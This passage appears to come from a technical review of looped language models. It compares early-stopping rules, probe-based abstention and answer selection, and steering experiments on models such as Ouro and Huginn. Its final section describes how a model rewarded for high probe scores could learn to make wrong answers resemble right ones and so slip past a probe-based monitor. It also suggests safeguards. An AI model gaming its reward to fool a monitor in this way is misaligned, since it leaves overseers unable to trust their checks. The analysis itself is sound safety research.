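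Popescu and colleagues separated the two jobs by freezing trained models and fitting new gates to their states. The new gates stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed shares, so gates can learn good stopping rules. They did no better than the original gates on models trained with a gate, because joint training had produced worse states. One model trained with a gate reached only 76.1% accuracy even with all six loops, compared with 100% for a model trained with fixed shares.

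Ouro's training partly avoids this problem because it includes a penalty that pushes exits towards an even spread across loops, so every loop's prediction keeps counting during training. On six multiple-choice benchmarks and both model sizes, the gate and the simple rules performed about equally. Averaged over the 12 combinations of benchmark and model size, the gate scored 69.2% with 3.27 loops, and the best simple rule scored 68.9% with 3.21. The simple rule was more accurate with fewer loops in three combinations, and the gate was in two. Each result comes from a single run, most differences are less than a percentage point, and the best simple rule varied between benchmarks.

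On ARC-Easy, stopping early with the gate cut Ouro-1.4B's average from 4 loops to 2.53 and made the model 1.58 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%.

### Thresholds on new questions

*LEV* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested early stopping on questions from sources outside the training data. It fine-tuned three looped models to choose between listed options without writing text: both sizes of Ouro, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice. The same readout scores the options after every loop, and training weights all loops equally.

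They then calibrated each loop separately by dividing its option scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which option scores highest. This step mattered little for stopping, since using one temperature for all loops, or none, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Even with separate temperatures, the expected calibration error on hard questions stayed between 0.18 and 0.26.

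Song and colleagues compared their stopping rules with a demanding baseline that randomly assigns a fixed share of questions to each depth. The larger Ouro model they tested scored 62.0% with two loops and 64.8% with three, averaged over two test collections. Running a random half of the questions with two loops and the rest with three would give 63.4% at an average of 2.5 loops. A stopping rule that also averages 2.5 loops has to beat that score to be worth using.

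For the Ouro models, confidence thresholds chosen on labelled questions scored 0.5 and 0.4 points below the fixed mix, though both intervals include zero. In the larger model, the answers that such a threshold accepted after one loop were right 94.8% of the time on the labelled set but only 78.9% of the time on a set from new sources. The average confidence fell only from 95.3% to 93.3%. First-loop confidence also barely predicted which wrong answers more loops would fix, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.61.

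The method that worked better predicts whether the current answer matches the one the last loop will give, rather than whether it is correct. A small classifier makes this prediction after each loop, using signals such as the top probability and whether the answer has just changed. Its training labels are the model's own last-loop answers, so it can learn from new questions that nobody has labeled with correct answers. The researchers set the classifier's threshold as low as they could while keeping 98% agreement with the last loop. The table gives the results on a test set that they opened only after finalizing the method.

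| Base model | Accuracy, all loops | Accuracy, early stopping | Computation used | Gain over fixed mix (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 60.1% | 59.3% | 80% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 64.6% | 63.7% | 78% | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 60.7% | 59.8% | 87% | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |

A random mix of depths would achieve most of the savings. The classifier isn't essential, since a plain threshold on the top probability came within 0.2 points of it when the researchers set the threshold the same way. Setting the threshold on the kind of question the model would face did help. This probably explains much of the difference from Popescu and colleagues' results. They chose their thresholds on validation questions from each benchmark and did not compare the rules with a fixed mix.

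A rule designed to match the last loop also reproduces its mistakes. For 12.6% of the questions in one of the two test collections, an earlier loop of the larger Ouro model was right and the last loop was wrong.

Kirin tried to choose the number of loops before running them. One method trained a probe on the prompt's first-loop states to predict how many loops a question needs, and the other used Ouro's exit gate. Kirin compared both with random assignments that gave the same number of questions to each depth. Over 19 computing budgets, the probe never beat the 95th percentile of the random assignments, and the gate did so once on one of two models.

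That test had only 50 held-out questions, and Ouro-RLTT left little room for improvement. With two attempts per question, the model solved 38% of the questions with one loop, 84% with two, 86% with three and 80% with four, so a policy that gives every question two loops is hard to beat. Song and colleagues found that even a plain confidence rule scored 2.2 to 3.8 points higher than the same kind of random assignment, so the answer after each loop may be a better guide than the prompt to how many loops a question needs.

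### Declining to answer

A model can also be more reliable if it withholds its least trustworthy answers. Kirin tested this on 614 held-out responses to the logic questions, accepting the 70% with the highest scores. Accuracy among the accepted responses was 92.6% when the scores included the probe's hidden-state inputs and 88.4% when they used only surface features (response length, token confidence and whether the response hit the token limit). That is about 32 wrong answers instead of 50 among roughly 430 accepted.

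The probe in this test reads everything up to the final-answer line, and many responses have stated their conclusion by then. That doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust a finished response. However, the baseline also omits question difficulty. When Kirin added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline, the probe's AUROC advantage held on the original 680 questions (0.106) but not clearly on 599 new ones (0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098). Some of the improvement in accepted answers could therefore come from rejecting answers to hard questions. A user may be happy with that, but simpler measures of difficulty might work as well.

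Kirin tested the probe that reads only the start of a response (48 tokens on the logic questions, 96 on GSM8K) against a stronger baseline. This baseline used the agreement among four sampled responses to each question, along with question features and the length, confidence and entropy of each finished response. Kirin measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible shares of accepted answers. Adding the probe changed this average by −0.04 percentage points on the logic questions (interval −0.14 to 0.05) and by +0.04 on GSM8K (−0.03 to 0.10). The narrow intervals show that the probe adds almost nothing once the responses are finished.

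The probe provides information about correctness that agreement between responses does not. Among 1,855 logic responses that matched every other usable response to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, although only 36 were wrong. The probe can also be used earlier, because it needs only the start of one response, while agreement needs several complete responses.

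### Choosing among finished answers

In another test, Kirin used a probe that reads each complete response to choose which of four responses to return. The choice matters only when the four include both right and wrong answers, so the table covers only those questions.

| Set of responses | Questions | Probe correct | Surface features correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled freely | 39 | 34 | 35 | 23.0 |
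| All four with a usable answer | 32 | 27 | 24 | 20.7 |

In the first set, 34 of the 39 questions had at least one response without a usable answer. For 26 of those 34, avoiding such responses was enough to guarantee a correct choice, and this can be done without reading hidden states. The second set removes this shortcut. On that set, the probe beats chance but gets three more questions right than surface features do, and the interval for the difference runs from −6 to 25 percentage points.

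The gain is also smaller over the full held-out set than in the table. The 32 questions come from a set of 110, and on the other 78 the four responses were all right or all wrong. Over all 110, the probe improves on a random choice by about 6 percentage points and on surface features by less than 3. Kirin did not compare the probe with taking the most common of the four answers.

The same limit applies to the classifier that Du and colleagues used to select among Huginn's responses. Huginn gave both right and wrong responses to only 6% of the SVAMP problems, so even a classifier with a perfect AUROC could raise accuracy there by less than six percentage points over random choice.

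### Answers from different depths

Different numbers of loops can also supply the candidates. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, trained looped models on whichever loop came closest to the known answer:

L = min over d of ℓ(d)

where ℓ(d) is the prediction loss after loop d. The other loops receive no direct training signal from that example, so different loops can specialize in different solutions.

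The method doesn't show users which loop to trust, because training uses the answer to select the best loop. For each programming problem, Huginn wrote six complete programs, running a different fixed number of loops each time, from 4 to 32. A problem counted as solved if any of the six programs passed the tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Fine-tuning | HumanEval, 32 loops | HumanEval, any of six | MBPP, 32 loops | MBPP, any of six |
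|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Last loop only | 26.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| Best loop | 29.9 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 44.2 |

The "any of six" columns show the best score a perfect selector could achieve with these programs. Even without fine-tuning, the programs written with fewer loops solved about one in seven of the MBPP problems that the 32-loop program missed. But writing all six programs takes a total of 96 loops per token, as many as writing three programs with 32 loops each, and three such attempts might solve as many problems. The researchers compared depth with repeated runs at equal compute only on puzzles.

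In one of these puzzles, the model had to complete a chessboard with ten queens so that none attacks another. A single run of 64 loops found 91% of all valid completions after best-loop training and 46% after last-loop training. A successful run moves from one valid board to another, so disagreement between loops does not indicate an error here. No probe is needed to choose a board, because anyone can check one directly.

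### Trying to improve the reasoning itself

Kirin's other attempts used a probe or a direction in the hidden states to influence what Ouro-RLTT computes. None improved its answers, but the tests differ greatly in what they could have detected.

| Attempt | Size of the test | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning copies of the state inside the loops | 48 tasks, about 5 of them informative | copies rarely differed in outcome | could not be tested |
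| Pruning responses after 80 tokens | 180 questions | 45.6% right, against 40.6% and 42.2% for choosing among three or four finished responses | unresolved |
| Steering along seven directions | mostly 6 to 12 tasks per direction | no consistent change | no effect found in small tests |
| Branching from disturbed states | 4 tasks | right answer found in 61% of cases, against 75% for ordinary sampling | no gain found in a very small test |
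| Training the model to respond to a direction | 90 questions, four responses each | +0.8 points (−3.6 to 5.0) | no effect found, but a few points possible |

In the first attempt, Kirin made slightly altered copies of the hidden state during the loops and used a ranking probe to choose which copies would continue. On nine tasks the probe had not been trained on, the copy with the best final answer survived 96 of 99 decisions. But the test gives no evidence for or against pruning inside the loops, because in 35 of the 48 tasks every copy ended with the same score, so a random choice would have done just as well on those tasks.

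Pruning unfinished responses tests whether an early reading is useful. Kirin generated six responses per question, kept the two that a ranking probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and returned the one that scored higher at the end. This method answered 45.6% of questions correctly, better than 95% of random prunings, so the early scores carried information. It led choosing among three finished responses by 5 points, but the interval, −2.2 to 12.2, includes zero. At least one of the six responses was right for 83.3% of the questions, so a perfect selector would have scored much higher than the probe.

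Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Kirin took directions from a probe's weights, from the average difference between successful and unsuccessful responses, and from small trained components, among other sources. The most ambitious component was trained by trial and error to raise a reward, and the reward did rise during training. On 12 new tasks with four samples each, the model scored 47.9% with this component, 45.8% with a random direction, and 43.8% without steering, so each score differs from the next by about one sample in 48. Most of the changes to the hidden states were tiny, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

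Kirin created branches by copying the state, perturbing the copy and letting it continue as a separate run. These branches produced new correct answers only with random sampling, and fewer than the same number of ordinary samples did.

Kirin tried to create the missing link between a direction and success by training a small set of additional weights, so that adding a fixed direction would go with right answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. Adding the direction after this training barely helped, and the training lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points. Without this training, adding the same direction happened to raise success from 50.8% to 55.3%, though Kirin gives no uncertainty interval for the difference. A separate round of general fine-tuning didn't help either, and the share of tasks with at least one right sample fell from 70.8% to 68.8%.

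### Why a predictive direction need not produce success

A probe learns to detect features that tend to accompany right answers, but those features may not help produce them. Suppose Ouro's right responses to problems like Anna's usually begin by restating the question. A probe could then predict success quite well from signs of restating. Pushing the hidden state in the probe's direction might lead the model to restate more questions, but it would still make arithmetic errors, such as writing that 3 bags of 4 apples make 11.

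The probe's own score can't reveal this. If w holds the probe's weights and one adds a multiple a of them to the state h, the score becomes

w · (h + a·w) = w · h + a · |w|²

For any positive a, the score goes up by a·|w|² immediately, whatever the later layers do with the change.

Ouro's states do respond to some interventions, such as Wang and Reid's concept replacements. The directions used for those replacements came from the Jacobian lens, which is based on how states affect later layers, whereas a probe's weights reflect only which states go with which outcomes. Wang and Reid's task was also much easier, since swapping France for China requires one specific change and getting a logic problem right may require many.

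Kirin tested a geometric explanation, that the disturbances used for branching could not reach the direction that separates success from failure, but the data did not support it. The disturbances could reach 1.8% of that direction, compared with 1.4% of a random direction and 2.3% of directions fitted to shuffled labels. Only 8 of the 344 branches in this analysis were right, so the direction is poorly known. Other possible causes are that the loops transform small changes in complicated ways, or that training never connected these directions to success. Kirin considers the last one the most promising to test.

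Rewarding the model for states that a probe scores highly could build that connection, but it could also make the probe useless. Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by making the states behind wrong answers resemble those behind right ones, and the reward is the same either way. On the logic questions, the probe mostly picked out wrong responses that would reach their answer early. A model rewarded for high scores might just learn to reach its answers later. Wrong responses would then score as well as right ones, and a monitor using the same probe would miss them.

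Kirin warns of this risk but did not run such training. The suggested safeguard is to combine the probe's score with a check of the answer, which limits the method to problems whose answers can be checked. A developer could also keep a separate probe out of training and test it regularly on new responses with known outcomes. However, a model that learns to mislead one probe may well mislead another that reads the same states.
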